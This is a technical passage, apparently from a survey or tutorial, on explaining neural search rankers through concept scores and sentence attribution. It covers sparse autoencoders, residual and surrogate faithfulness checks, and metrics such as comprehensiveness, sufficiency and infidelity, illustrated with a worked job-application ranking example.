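With token-level concepts, the quickest way to re-project is to add up the token scores within each sentence. This takes one run of the model, however many sentences there are, but token scores are noisy. Goldberg and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, where the concept "person" scored high on the dog. A concept that is present can also score low. In one set of photographs labelled for surface materials, at most about 40% of the activations inside a concept's region stood out clearly from those in photographs without the concept.

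The highest scores were much more reliable, and Goldberg and colleagues call the tokens that have them *SuperActivators*. Detection usually worked best when the threshold admitted only the top 5% to 10% of scores from places where the concept was present. They also prove, for a simplified transformer, why such a group should form. Suppose an attention head picks out a concept in the text and writes it back more strongly. Each layer then multiplies the gap between two tokens' concept scores by

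1 + λγ*V̄*

where γ and λ measure how strongly the head reads and writes the concept, and *V̄* is an attention-weighted variance of the concept scores. If a few scores are already much higher than the rest, the gaps at the top grow fastest.

A concept can be located in a text by averaging the activations of the text's SuperActivators and using that average as the target instead of the general concept direction. A standard attribution method, such as LIME, then estimates how much each token contributes to the similarity between the text's activations and that target. On the student essays and a set of everyday photographs, the new target matched human annotations at least as well as the general direction with all nine attribution methods tested. It also did better on faithfulness tests that add or remove the top-rated tokens. Those tests measure similarity to the target, though, so some of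 the improvement may come from using a target made from the text itself.

SuperActivators are better at confirming that a concept is present than at finding every sentence that supports it. If S1 has the strongest "nursing licence" token and S2's strongest token falls just below the threshold, the method identifies only S1. A strict threshold also loses most of its advantage with sparse autoencoder features, perhaps because their training already removes most weak activations.

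A token's score can also depend on other sentences, because encoding mixes information between words. This is also why hiding a word's vector after encoding leaves traces of it in its neighbours. "Harrow House" in S3 might score high on "children's nursing" only because S4 explains what Harrow House is. Reading the token scores directly would then attribute the concept entirely to S3, even though it needs both sentences.

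Scoring each sentence alone prevents this mixing but misses any information the context supplied. "I spent six years at Harrow House" contains nothing about children or hospitals, so both S3 and S4 could score zero on relevant experience.

### Sparse autoencoders in search models

Several recent studies apply sparse autoencoders to search models. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, give the most detailed evidence about rankings. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on the vectors that SimLM, a separate encoder, produced for 8.8 million MS MARCO passages and half a million queries. Different versions of the autoencoder allowed an average of 32 to 128 active features per text.

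The rebuilt vectors lost some search quality. When they replaced the originals, the mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.411 to 0.371 with 128 active features and to 0.328 with 32. However, the features were easier to interpret when fewer were active. A language model was given nine passages that strongly activated a feature and one that didn't, and had to find the odd one out. It succeeded 86% of the time with 32 active features and 76% with 128, compared with 46% for the ordinary dimensions of SimLM's vectors. A practitioner therefore has to choose between a clearer description and one that covers more of the score.

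In their test of whether the features help people predict the ranker, six graduate students judged 600 pairs of passages. For each pair, the students saw the query, both passages, and descriptions of the active features with their strengths, then predicted which passage SimLM ranked higher. They were right 90% to 94% of the time, depending on the type of pair.

There was no comparison group without the descriptions, so some of that accuracy may come from the students' own sense of relevance. The most informative pairs are the ones where SimLM ranked the passage labelled as the right answer below another passage. Students who simply picked the better answer would often be wrong on these pairs, yet the students were right 92% of the time. The labels are incomplete, so some of the higher-ranked passages may also have been good answers, but the result is still fairly strong evidence that the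 descriptions carried information about the ranker.

For example, SimLM failed on the query "which pathogen depends on living cells". The correct passage, on viruses, activated a feature for things that need host cells, but the query didn't. SimLM instead ranked a passage about immune defences near the top, which shared with the query a feature described as "immune system influenced by stress and lifestyle". An engineer could see from these features that SimLM had missed the part of the query about dependence.

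Park and colleagues tested transfer in two ways. They first trained new autoencoders for two other encoders, TAS-B and GTR-T5. With 128 active features, the rebuilt vectors kept 87% and 86% of the original NDCG on a 2019 search benchmark. This shows that the method works on other rankers, though each one needed its own features. They then applied the SimLM autoencoder, without retraining, to a collection of covid research and a collection of medical and nutrition texts. The rankings from the rebuilt vectors had rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.90 with the originals, so the features held up fairly well on unfamiliar text. The same check would be worth repeating on job applications, which differ from web passages in other ways.

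Later work follows the same pattern. *Xetrieval* (2026) describes an autoencoder for query and document vectors, with a language model writing the feature descriptions. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to medical search, with clinicians reviewing the interpretations. However, Park and colleagues' features apply to whole passages, so finding the responsible sentence still requires removing sentences or scoring each one alone.

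*Latent Terms* keeps the link to individual tokens. Clavié and colleagues take a trained search model, use an autoencoder to turn each token's activation into at most 16 active features out of 32,768, and sum each feature over the document. They take the square root of each sum and treat the features as words in the BM25 formula. The autoencoder learns from ordinary web text, with no examples of queries and answers.

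Across 15 search datasets, the method raised the average NDCG of two separate encoders, Contriever from 0.415 to 0.474 and the stronger Nomic from 0.521 to 0.526. It lowered the average for GTE-ModernColBERT, which compares individual tokens, from 0.547 to 0.500. With a plain BERT model not trained for search, the method reached only 0.245, so much of the useful information comes from search training. Most features stood for broad topics, about a third for particular words, and roughly a tenth for narrow ideas such as buying.

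Because the method sums token scores, readers can see how much each sentence adds to a feature. These sums explain the new BM25 ranking, which differs from the search model's own ranking, as the changes in NDCG show. Sentences' effects on a feature's value also aren't additive, because the method takes the square root of the sum. If S1 and S2 each contribute 4 to a licence feature, the document's value is √8, or about 2.83. Deleting S1 lowers it by about 0.83, although S1 alone would give it a value of 2.

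### The two-step attribution

A re-projection shows which sentences carry a concept, and a concept's weight shows how much the ranker's score depends on it. Multiplying the two gives a sentence attribution. To see when this works, start with the vector *h*(X) that the ranker computes for text X just before the score. Concept extraction rewrites it as

*h*(X) = Σₖ cₖ(X) · *v*ₖ + *b* + *e*(X)

where cₖ(X) is the text's score on concept *k*, *v*ₖ is the concept's direction, *b* is a constant and *e*(X) is whatever the concepts miss. Suppose the ranker's last step is a weighted sum, *w* · *h*(X), perhaps plus a constant. Concept *k* then has a weight of

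ωₖ = *w* · *v*ₖ

in the score. Subtracting the score of A without Sᵢ from the score of A gives

r(Sᵢ) = Σₖ ωₖ · [cₖ(A) − cₖ(A without Sᵢ)] + *w* · [*e*(A) − *e*(A without Sᵢ)]

The left side is the direct occlusion value. The sum over concepts is the *two-step attribution*. The two are equal if the score is a weighted sum of the concept scores plus a remainder that doesn't change when the sentence is removed.

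A joint encoder like Qiao and Liu's meets the first condition. So does a separate encoder that uses a dot product, with the query's vector in place of *w*, so the concept weights change with every query. A cosine score doesn't quite meet it, because it also divides by the length of the text's vector, which removing a sentence can change.

Measuring a concept's importance is also simpler when the last step is a weighted sum. Fel, Boutin and colleagues prove that four standard methods, including occlusion and integrated gradients, then rank the concepts optimally for tests that add or delete concepts. Their experiments were on image classifiers, but the proof holds whenever the last step is a weighted sum.

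The formula fails when concepts interact. Suppose experience counts only for licensed applicants, so the score is 1 + 3c₁ + 2c₁c₂. A still scores 6. A common method sets each concept's weight to the rate at which the score changes with that concept at A, which gives 5 for the licence and 2 for experience. A single sentence that carried both concepts would then get 7 points, although deleting it would lower the score by only 5.

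The part that the concepts miss can be large. The vectors Park and colleagues rebuilt from 32 active features lost a fifth of SimLM's mean reciprocal rank. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a model designed to make this part visible. Each output score splits exactly into named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder, and adding these up over a chunk of the model's answer gives each concept's contribution to that chunk. Tracing those contributions to sentences in the input would still require re-projection.

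Measuring the part of the effect that the concepts miss takes no extra model calls, because the ranker's run after each deletion already gives both the new score and the new concept scores. If deleting S3 lowers the score by 2 and the concepts account for 1.6, the report should list the other 0.4 as unexplained. So when the two-step attribution uses the same deletions as direct occlusion, it takes no less compute and is no more accurate. Its advantage is that it divides each sentence's effect among concepts.

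In the nurse example, the concepts miss nothing and the score is exactly 1 + 3c₁ + 2c₂. The table compares two re-projections, one that deletes each sentence and one that scores each sentence alone:

| Sentence | Change in c₁, c₂ when deleted | Attribution by deletion | c₁, c₂ when alone | Attribution when alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 3 |
| S2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 0 | 3 |
| S3 | 0, 1 | 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
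| S4 | 0, 1 | 2 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| S5 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Deletion credits only the experience sentences, and scoring sentences alone credits only the licence sentences. Both methods gave the same numbers without concepts, so concept scores don't solve the problem of redundant or jointly needed evidence.

Concept scores make the problem easier to spot. The licence contributes 3 points to A's score, but deletion assigns its sentences a total of 0. Experience contributes 2 points, but its sentences get a total of 4. A total below the concept's contribution suggests that several sentences repeat the same evidence, and a total above it suggests that they depend on each other. Comparing totals by concept works even when the overall total looks right. If experience contributed 3 points, its sentences would get 6 and the licence's would still get 0, so the two errors would cancel in the overall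 total.

When the score is a weighted sum of concept scores, each sentence's Shapley value also splits into one part per concept. Each run of the ranker on a subset of sentences gives every concept score, so the same runs yield a Shapley value for each sentence and concept. In application A, the values of S1 and S2 come entirely from the licence score, and those of S3 and S4 come entirely from the experience score.

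Listing the concept contributions of both applications side by side helps explain A's margin over B. If B also has a licence, the list shows that A's whole 1-point lead comes from experience, which adds 2 points to A's score and 1 to B's. Shapley values for A's sentences would still give S1 and S2 a total of 3 points, because those values are computed from deletions in A alone.

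## Checking that a concept score depends on the sentences it highlights

A re-projection that puts application A's score for "relevant experience" on S3 and S4 will look right to a recruiter. Highlights that look right can still mislead in four ways:

| Problem | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The concept score comes from other sentences | Deleting the highlighted sentences barely lowers it | Delete other groups of sentences and compare the drops |
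| The encoder has mixed information between sentences | A sentence's token scores change when a different sentence goes | Delete the other sentences one at a time and read the token scores again |
| The concepts miss part of what the ranker uses | A deletion changes the ranker's score but not the concept scores | Subtract the explained effect from the direct effect |
| The concept has the wrong name | The score is high for texts that the name doesn't fit | Write counterexamples to the name |

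A concept score can detect its concept reliably and still have any of these problems, so it makes sense to test detection and location separately, as Goldberg and colleagues do.

### Scores that rest on the wrong part of the input

The clearest evidence comes from bird photographs. A concept bottleneck model predicts scores for named concepts, such as "curved beak", and then predicts the species from those scores alone. A concept embedding model (CEM) is a variant that passes a small vector for each concept to the final step instead of a single number. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, examined both kinds of model on a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species, using 112 concepts.

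They blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to and measured how far the concept's score fell. For comparison, they also blurred random regions and unrelated parts. They ran this test on a CEM and on a model built to be local, in which each concept score comes from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The two models use different scales, so the numbers are comparable only within a column:

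| Blurred region | Drop in CEM's score (scale 0 to 1) | Drop in local model's score (scale −1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The right part | 0.034 | 0.437 |
| An unrelated part | 0.031 | 0.284 |
| A random region | 0.017 | 0.082 |

Blurring the correct part changed the CEM's predicted species in 19.4% of cases, while the concept score hardly changed. Missingness bias may explain some of those changes, since blurred patches are unusual in photographs. Either way, someone reading the concept scores could not have told why the prediction changed.

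The local model seems much better on average, but its results for head concepts are very different from its results for other concepts. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their concepts by only 0.135. The patch with the highest score was close to the right part for 80% of head concepts and 18% of body concepts. The model was often using the head to predict what the body looked like.

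This happens because, in the usual version of this dataset, every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even if the bird's legs are hidden. Anything that identifies the species therefore predicts all of its concepts, and the head identifies it best. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the local model on labels for individual photographs, the figures became 59% for the head and 46% for the body.

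The same thing could happen with job applications. Suppose someone trains the "relevant experience" concept with labels based on occupation, so that every nurse's application counts as showing experience. A nursing licence then predicts the label well, and A's concept score might be

0.9 · [S1 or S2 is present] + 0.1 · [S3 and S4 are both present]

Deleting S3 or S4 lowers this score by 0.1, but deleting S1 or S2 alone does not. A re-projection that deletes one sentence at a time would therefore highlight S3 and S4, as the recruiter expected, even though 90% of the score comes from the licence. Deleting S1 and S2 together lowers the score to 0.1, which exposes the error. The comparison should therefore include the sentences for each of the other main concepts, deleted as a group, as well as some filler.

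Unusually high concept accuracy is another warning sign. The species-wide labels agreed with what annotators recorded for individual photographs only about 82% of the time, but the CEM matched the species-wide labels about 95% of the time. A model that judged each photograph by what was visible in it should have matched them less often. For applications, the equivalent check is how often careful readers, given only the text, agree with the training labels.

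### Scores that depend on context

You can test whether a sentence's token scores depend on other text by deleting each of the other sentences in turn and rerunning the encoder. If "Harrow House" in S3 scores 1 on "children's nursing" in the full application but 0.2 without S4, most of that score depends on S4. The highlight should then cover both sentences.

Averaging the final activations within one region doesn't solve this. *What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) tested that approach on images, using the concept values as premises in certificates that justify a prediction. The certificates were wrong 13.8% of the time on combinations of concepts that were new to the model. The equivalent for text is averaging the final token vectors in each sentence, which include information the encoder brought in from other sentences.

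Saralajew and colleagues also measured how much extra information context adds. They trained simple classifiers to identify the species from concept scores alone. The classifiers were right 72% of the time with scores from a network that could use the whole photograph, 43% with scores from 33-pixel patches, and 16% with scores from 9-pixel patches. Smaller patches also made the concepts less accurate, so some of the drop came from losing useful information.

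For comparison, classifiers that received the human annotations for each photograph identified the species at most 37.5% of the time. Those annotations are noisy, so 37.5% isn't a strict limit, but it suggests that the 72% accuracy came partly from information beyond the named concepts. Similarly, if a ranker's concept scores predict its ranking far better than human ratings of the same concepts do, the scores probably carry other information too.

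### The residual check

A concept score can be well located and still leave out much of what the ranker uses. The residual check takes the direct effect of a deletion and subtracts the part that the concepts explain:

residual(Sᵢ) = r(Sᵢ) − Σₖ ωₖ · [cₖ(A) − cₖ(A without Sᵢ)]

The nurse ranker's score is 1 + 3c₁ + 2c₂, where concept 1 is the licence and concept 2 is the experience. The table shows the residuals when the set of concepts lacks one or the other:

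| Deleted from A | Direct effect | Residual without concept 2 | Residual without concept 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| S1 and S2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| S3 and S4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Leaving out concept 2 gives S3 a residual of 2. That is more than A's 1-point lead over B, so the remaining concepts can't explain why A ranks first. Concept 1 would be a bigger omission, but only a group deletion would reveal it.

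If the ranker's last step isn't a weighted sum, the concepts have no fixed weights. Another option is to remove the concept from the activations and run the rest of the ranker. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) gives the formula for removing a concept direction **z** from an activation **x**:

**x**′ = **x** − (**x** · **z** / ‖**z**‖²) **z**

Suppose S3 affects the score only through concept 2. If we remove concept 2's direction from the activations of both the full text and the text without S3, the two texts should get the same score. Any remaining difference is an effect of S3 that concept 2 doesn't explain. This test can remove too much when concepts overlap. If one concept points along (1, 0) and another along (1, 1), removing the first direction turns (1, 1) into (0, 1), which damages the second concept.

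A whole model can also be checked by comparing its accuracy with that of a linear classifier given only its concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues did this for the CEM. With species-wide labels, the CEM was right 76.9% of the time and the classifier 69.7%. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 67.5% and 52.2%. A similar classifier given the CEM's internal vectors nearly matched the CEM in the first case and slightly beat it in the second, so the missing information was in those vectors rather than in the scores that users see.

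Incomplete concept sets are also a problem for text models. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho et al., 2025) proposes a text classifier meant to address this problem.

### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

If an explanation lists concepts and their importance, a reader should be able to combine them and get something close to the model's output. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, turn this into a test. They build a *surrogate*, a simple stand-in for the model that uses only what the explanation contains. For a ranker, it would be

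ŝ(X) = *b* + Σₖ αₖ · cₖ(X)

where αₖ is the importance that the explanation gives to concept *k*. The test is how far ŝ(X) is from the real score over many texts.

Kumar and Ahuja prefer this to tests that delete concepts from the activations, like those used for COCKATIEL and CRAFT. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, may change other concepts, and may create activations unlike any the model normally produces. They also reject surrogates too complicated for a reader to follow, since these can rely on computations that the explanation leaves out.

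The surrogate-based measure was compared with two older ones on an image classifier whose last step is linear, so the weights of that step explain it perfectly. The surrogate's error in the predicted probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0 with this perfect explanation, 0.86 when the importances were replaced with random numbers, and 0.88 when the concepts were replaced too. One older measure still gave a perfect result with random importances because it doesn't use them. The other trains a small network to reconstruct the activations. In one version, its output matched the classifier's top choice 9% of the time with the perfect explanation and 97.6% of the time with the random one.

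With random importances, Kumar and Ahuja's surrogate still matched the classifier's top choice 97.5% of the time, but its rank correlation with it across all classes was only 0.13. A test on a ranker should therefore compare the full ranking as well as the top text.

They then tested seven methods of finding concepts, and none did well. On photographs of objects, a sparse autoencoder had the lowest probability error at 0.195, while CRAFT's was 0.878. The highest rank correlation was 0.37. The most relevant result for pointwise rankers comes from a model that estimates a person's age from a photograph, because that model also outputs a single number. The sparse autoencoder's surrogate differed from the model's estimate by 3.67 years on average, and the only other method tested on that model differed by 32.6 years.

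Some of the poor results may not apply to rankers. Most of the methods find separate concepts for each class from images of that class, and Kumar and Ahuja think this makes them fail on other classes. A ranker with one score doesn't have this problem. CRAFT may also be at a disadvantage because its importances are Sobol indices, which aren't meant to be weights. In the nurse example, the indices are 0.69 and 0.31, which puts the two concepts in the right order, but using them as weights gives A a score of 2 instead of 6.

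The surrogate test and the residual check find different omissions. If concept 1 is missing, the surrogate gives A a score of 3 instead of 6, which reveals the omission without any deletions. But if every application in the test set shows experience and the constant *b* is fitted to that set, *b* can absorb the 2 points, so the surrogate makes no errors even without concept 2. Deleting S3 still leaves a residual of 2.

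Kumar and Ahuja's test applies only to the model's last layer, and it doesn't involve sentences. An explanation could pass it even if its concepts had the wrong names and highlighted the wrong sentences.

### Names that fit the highlights but not the feature

The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats a feature's name as a hypothesis to test on new examples and near misses. It also recommends checking whether the same description fits unrelated features. A description such as "professional background" doesn't identify a feature if it fits 50 features equally well.

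*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a way to look for counterexamples:

1. Give a language model the words and texts that activate the feature most, and ask it what pattern the feature detects.
2. Have it write texts that contain the pattern but not the concept.
3. Have it paraphrase the activating texts, keeping the meaning but changing the wording.
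4. Run all the new texts through the original model and record the feature's highest activation in each.

Suppose S3, "I spent six years at Harrow House", strongly activates a feature called "nursing experience". We could test that label with a counterexample, such as "I spent six years at sea", and a paraphrase, such as "From 2015 to 2021 I worked on a children's ward". If the counterexample activates the feature and the paraphrase doesn't, the feature probably detects the phrase about six years. S3 is still the right sentence to highlight, but the explanation for highlighting it is wrong.

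Automatic scores for feature descriptions don't replace this check. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that they measure the quality of the description, not whether the feature is genuine. It also warns about testing thousands of features at once. If none of the 24,576 features in Park and colleagues' autoencoder were related to the ranking, testing each one for a link with high rankings at the usual 5% threshold would still produce about 1,229 false positives on average.

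A correct name also doesn't show that the model uses the feature. The survey separates three claims: that a feature predicts sentiment, that changing it can steer sentiment, and that the model's judgement of sentiment depends on it. Each claim needs its own test, and the third is the one that matters for a ranker.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tests concepts and their descriptions together by measuring whether they help a language model, mainly GPT-4o-mini, predict a text classifier's output. The language model first receives the task and, in some versions, a list of the important concepts for each class. It then sees 20 texts with the classifier's predictions and predicts the classifier's output for 20 new ones. The classifier got half of the 40 texts wrong, so always giving the correct answer is a poor strategy.

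The explanations helped only when the researchers hid the class names, for example by changing "surgeon" to "Class_0", and the gain was then clear. With the real names, GPT-4o-mini seems to have done the task itself and ignored the concepts. Across all settings, concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation helped most, followed by those from sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis. Concepts from principal component analysis ranked below giving no explanation.

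Describing a concept by the five words that activated it most worked better than using a label from a list written by OpenAI's o1 model. The label method chose the label whose example sentences activated the concept most, so this result doesn't show that labels are always worse, but raw words are a sensible baseline.

Poché and colleagues never show explanations for the texts in the final round, because the explanations could give away the answer. Park and colleagues' test with graduate students has this weakness, since the students saw the active features and their strengths for the same passages they had to order. A reader who sees that A gets 3 points for its licence and 2 for experience, while B gets 3 and 1, can put A first just by adding the points.

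A version for rankers could show 20 pairs of applications with the ranker's choices and a general list of concepts, then ask for predictions of the ranker's choices on 20 new pairs. It would need a comparison group that isn't shown the concepts, and enough pairs in which the ranker's choice is surprising. Human readers would still have to confirm the result, since Poché and colleagues have no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order. The test also doesn't check which sentences a concept came from.

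### Selecting the text before scoring the concepts

Another approach is to build a model that has to choose its evidence first. CLARITY, a text classifier by Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability*, works in four steps:

1. An encoder, such as a smaller version of BERT, turns the whole text into one vector per token.
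2. A selector keeps a small share of the tokens, usually about 20%, and training favours unbroken spans.
3. A second component turns the selected vectors into concept scores.
4. A classifier predicts the label from those scores.

With the smaller encoder, CLARITY averaged 90.9% accuracy on five datasets of reviews, news and encyclopedia entries, compared with 91.2% for ordinary BERT, so selecting evidence first lowered accuracy only slightly.

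But the selection happens after encoding, so the selected vectors already contain information from the rest of the text. Bailleux and colleagues tested faithfulness by comparing predictions from the full text with predictions from the selected tokens alone, and the two agreed 88% of the time on average. If the classifier had used only the selected words, removing the rest of the text should not have changed its predictions. Some of the disagreement may come from masking the other words, but Bailleux and colleagues attribute 42% of the failures to implicit information outside the selected text. CLARITY also has an optional connection that lets the classifier bypass the concepts and use the encoder's output.

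CLARITY uses one selection for all the concepts, so it doesn't show which span produced which concept. *EDUCE* does, because it selects one excerpt per concept.

CLARITY's concepts are also hard to tell apart. In Bailleux and colleagues' analysis, the ten most active concepts always appeared together. One scored 0.87 or 0.88 whether the review was about food, service, ambience or noise, so it probably measured general sentiment. When they changed individual concepts in five examples, four predictions hardly moved, and the fifth flipped no matter which concept they changed. Listing each concept's contribution separately would be misleading for a model like this.

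CLARITY can explain only its own predictions, so it can't be used to audit an existing ranker, but it is an option for someone building a new one. The builder could stop the leak between sentences by encoding each one separately, but this would lose context. They would still need to take care with the labels, because the local bird model used heads to predict bodies even though nothing leaked in from outside its patches.

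## Testing whether an attribution is faithful to the ranker

Real rankers, unlike the nurse ranker, have no simple formula to check an attribution against. A practitioner has to alter the text, rerun the ranker and check whether the output changes as the attribution implies. There are several ways to do this, and they can give opposite results for the same attribution.

### Four common measures

Two of the measures test a rationale *R* for a text *X*. DeYoung and colleagues introduced both in 2020 for classifiers, using the probability of the predicted class. For a ranker, *f* can be the score or the margin over a rival:

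COMP(R) = f(X) − f(X without R)

SUFF(R) = f(X) − f(R alone)

*Comprehensiveness* is the fall in the score after deleting the rationale, and higher is better. *Sufficiency* is the fall after deleting everything else, and lower is better. A rationale's sufficiency is therefore the comprehensiveness of the sentences it leaves out. In application A, the rationale S1, S3 and S4 has a perfect sufficiency of 0, because those sentences alone keep the score at 6. Its comprehensiveness is only 2, because S2 still states the licence without them.

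Some papers reverse whether high or low scores are good, so it is worth checking before comparing numbers. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adapts the two measures to generated text and treats high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness as good.

A *deletion curve* tests the order of an attribution. It shows the score after deleting the top-rated sentence, then the top two, and so on. One summary is the average fall over *L* steps:

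AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σₖ [f(X) − f(X without the top *k* sentences)], for *k* from 0 to *L*

*Infidelity* tests the numbers themselves. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give a general formula from Yeh and colleagues. For sentence deletion, it becomes

INFD = average over sets D of ( Σ_{i in D} aᵢ − [f(X) − f(X without D)] )²

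where aᵢ is the attribution of sentence *i*. Lower is better, and 0 means that the attributions predict the effect of every deletion tested.

Here is how two attributions of application A do on the last two measures:

| Attribution for S1 to S5 | Average fall | Infidelity, single deletions | Infidelity, all 32 subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out: 0, 0, 2, 2, 0 | 2.17 or 2.67 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Shapley: 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1.3 | 0.88 |

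The average fall for leave-one-out depends on how ties are broken, because S1, S2 and S5 tie at zero. It is 2.67 if S5 goes last and 2.17 otherwise. Averaged over all ways of breaking the tie, it is 2.33, the same as the average for a random order. Only 8 of the 120 possible orders do better than the Shapley order.

Infidelity depends on which deletions are tested. Leave-one-out has zero infidelity on single deletions, because those are what it measures, but it does much worse than Shapley values when all subsets are tested. An infidelity score therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which sets were deleted.

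### Re-ranking texts from their rationales

A rationale might keep a text's score nearly unchanged and still lose the order, if the rivals are close. The natural adaptation of sufficiency to a ranking is to reduce every text to its rationale, score them all again, and correlate the new order with the old one. Averaged over a set of queries *Q*, this gives the *mean rank correlation*:

MRC = (1/|Q|) · Σ over queries of τ(order from full texts, order from rationales)

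where τ is Kendall's tau or another rank correlation. Suppose B and C each have one sentence that does all the work, so their rationales keep them at 5 and 3.5. If A's rationale is S1, A scores 4, the new order is B, A, C, and tau is 0.33. If A's rationale is S3, A scores 1 and drops to last, and tau is −0.33.

Pandian and colleagues applied this measure to five rankers, using 54 queries from a 2020 web-search benchmark. The rankers were BM25, ColBERT, a separate encoder called TCT-ColBERT, and two joint encoders, MonoT5 and MonoElectra. The four neural rankers reordered BM25's top 1,000 results.

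Occlusion supplied all the rationales. For passages, which averaged 3.4 sentences, the procedure masked a sample of segments together, divided the relative change in score equally among them, and added up each segment's shares over repeated samples. The rationale was either the top sentence or the top six windows of five words each. The table shows retrieval quality for the top ten, followed by the rank correlations:

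| Ranker | NDCG, top 10 | Sentence, top 10 | Sentence, top 50 | Windows, top 10 | Windows, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.491 | 0.400 | 0.150 | 0.303 | 0.123 |
| ColBERT | 0.690 | 0.450 | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.106 |
| TCT-ColBERT | 0.690 | 0.294 | 0.148 | 0.193 | 0.097 |
| MonoT5 | 0.713 | 0.348 | 0.223 | 0.184 | 0.110 |
| MonoElectra | 0.746 | 0.417 | 0.226 | 0.264 | 0.130 |

The study's headline finding is that MonoElectra retrieved best, but ColBERT had the most consistent sentence rationales for the top ten. This finding is fairly weak because the gap is 0.03 over 54 queries, and MonoElectra leads on both for the top 50. The results for individual queries are better evidence that retrieval quality and consistency are separate. Within each ranker, the two had only a small correlation, and for MonoT5 it was negative.

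Pandian and colleagues also tested whole documents, which averaged 55.7 sentences. They gave each document the score of its best three-sentence chunk and used one sentence as the rationale. The neural rankers' correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.25 for the top 10 and from 0.27 to 0.33 for the top 50. MonoElectra was the most consistent in the top 10 and MonoT5 in the top 50. With the longer list, consistency was lower for passages but higher for documents, perhaps because long documents further down the list still contain some partly relevant sentences.

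The BM25 result makes it hard to accept Pandian and colleagues' reading of a low correlation as a sign that the rationales miss the true reason for the scores. BM25 is a public formula based on matching words and text length, with no hidden reasoning for a rationale to get wrong, yet its sentence rationales reached only 0.400. Occlusion may sometimes have picked a poor sentence, but much of the loss probably comes from cutting a passage down to one sentence, whichever sentence is chosen. If a passage's matching words are spread over three sentences, no single sentence can reproduce its score.

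The comparison between sentences and word windows has a similar problem. Pandian and colleagues suggest that sentences did better partly because transformers favour well-formed text, but sentences also did better with BM25, which ignores word order. Longer rationales also raised consistency, because a rationale that includes nearly the whole text will nearly reproduce the ranking. Their other measure, the overlap between rationales and passages that people had judged relevant, fell for documents as the rationales grew.

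In the passage experiment, the formula uses the absolute change in score, so a sentence that lowers a passage's score can become its rationale. For documents, the study used the signed change, which is the better choice for anyone repeating the experiment.

The study kept the explanation method fixed to compare rankers. To test an attribution method, a practitioner should instead keep the ranker fixed and vary the method, using rationales of equal length. Random sentences are an essential baseline because, in a passage of three or four sentences, a random one may preserve much of the ranking.

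Later ranking studies have used other tests. Chowdhury and colleagues rebuilt the order by adding up word attributions, and Heuss and colleagues compared feature attributions with carefully computed reference values. Neither test uses the ranker to score texts cut down to their rationales, so both avoid unnatural inputs during evaluation, but they don't show whether the ranker would produce the same order from the rationales alone.

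Comprehensiveness can also be measured for a ranking, by deleting every text's rationale and checking how far the order changes. Evidence that the texts share, such as a licence that both A and B hold, can score low on this test, which is appropriate when the goal is to explain the order.

### When the measures disagree

Different rationales for application A win on different measures:

| Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
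|---|---|---|
| S3 | 2 | 5 |
| S1 | 0 | 2 |
| S1, S2 | 3 | 2 |
| S1, S2, S3 | 5 | 2 |
| S1, S3, S4 | 2 | 0 |
| S1, S2, S3, S4 | 5 | 0 |

Among one-sentence rationales, S3 scores best on comprehensiveness and S1 on sufficiency. With two sentences, no pair scores better than S1 and S2 on either measure. With three, the measures disagree again, because the best rationale for comprehensiveness includes both copies of the licence, while the best for sufficiency includes both halves of the experience. A four-sentence rationale satisfies both measures, but it leaves out only the filler. Testing at a single length can therefore mislead. DeYoung and colleagues average over rationales containing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, but for sentences, listing the results by length is clearer.

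Shanklin and colleagues prove that such conflicts go beyond rationales like these. Their proof constructs a model with four features, all present in the input being explained, which scores 20. Deleting the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They then compare three attributions of this one output. Infidelity uses single deletions, and the rationale for the other two measures is the pair of features with the highest attributions:

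| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | features 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different attribution scores best on each measure, even though the model is an ordinary one in which adding a feature never lowers the score. An auditor who used only sufficiency would rank the first attribution last, although it exactly predicts the effect of each single deletion. The proof shows that such reversals are possible, but not how often they happen in practice.

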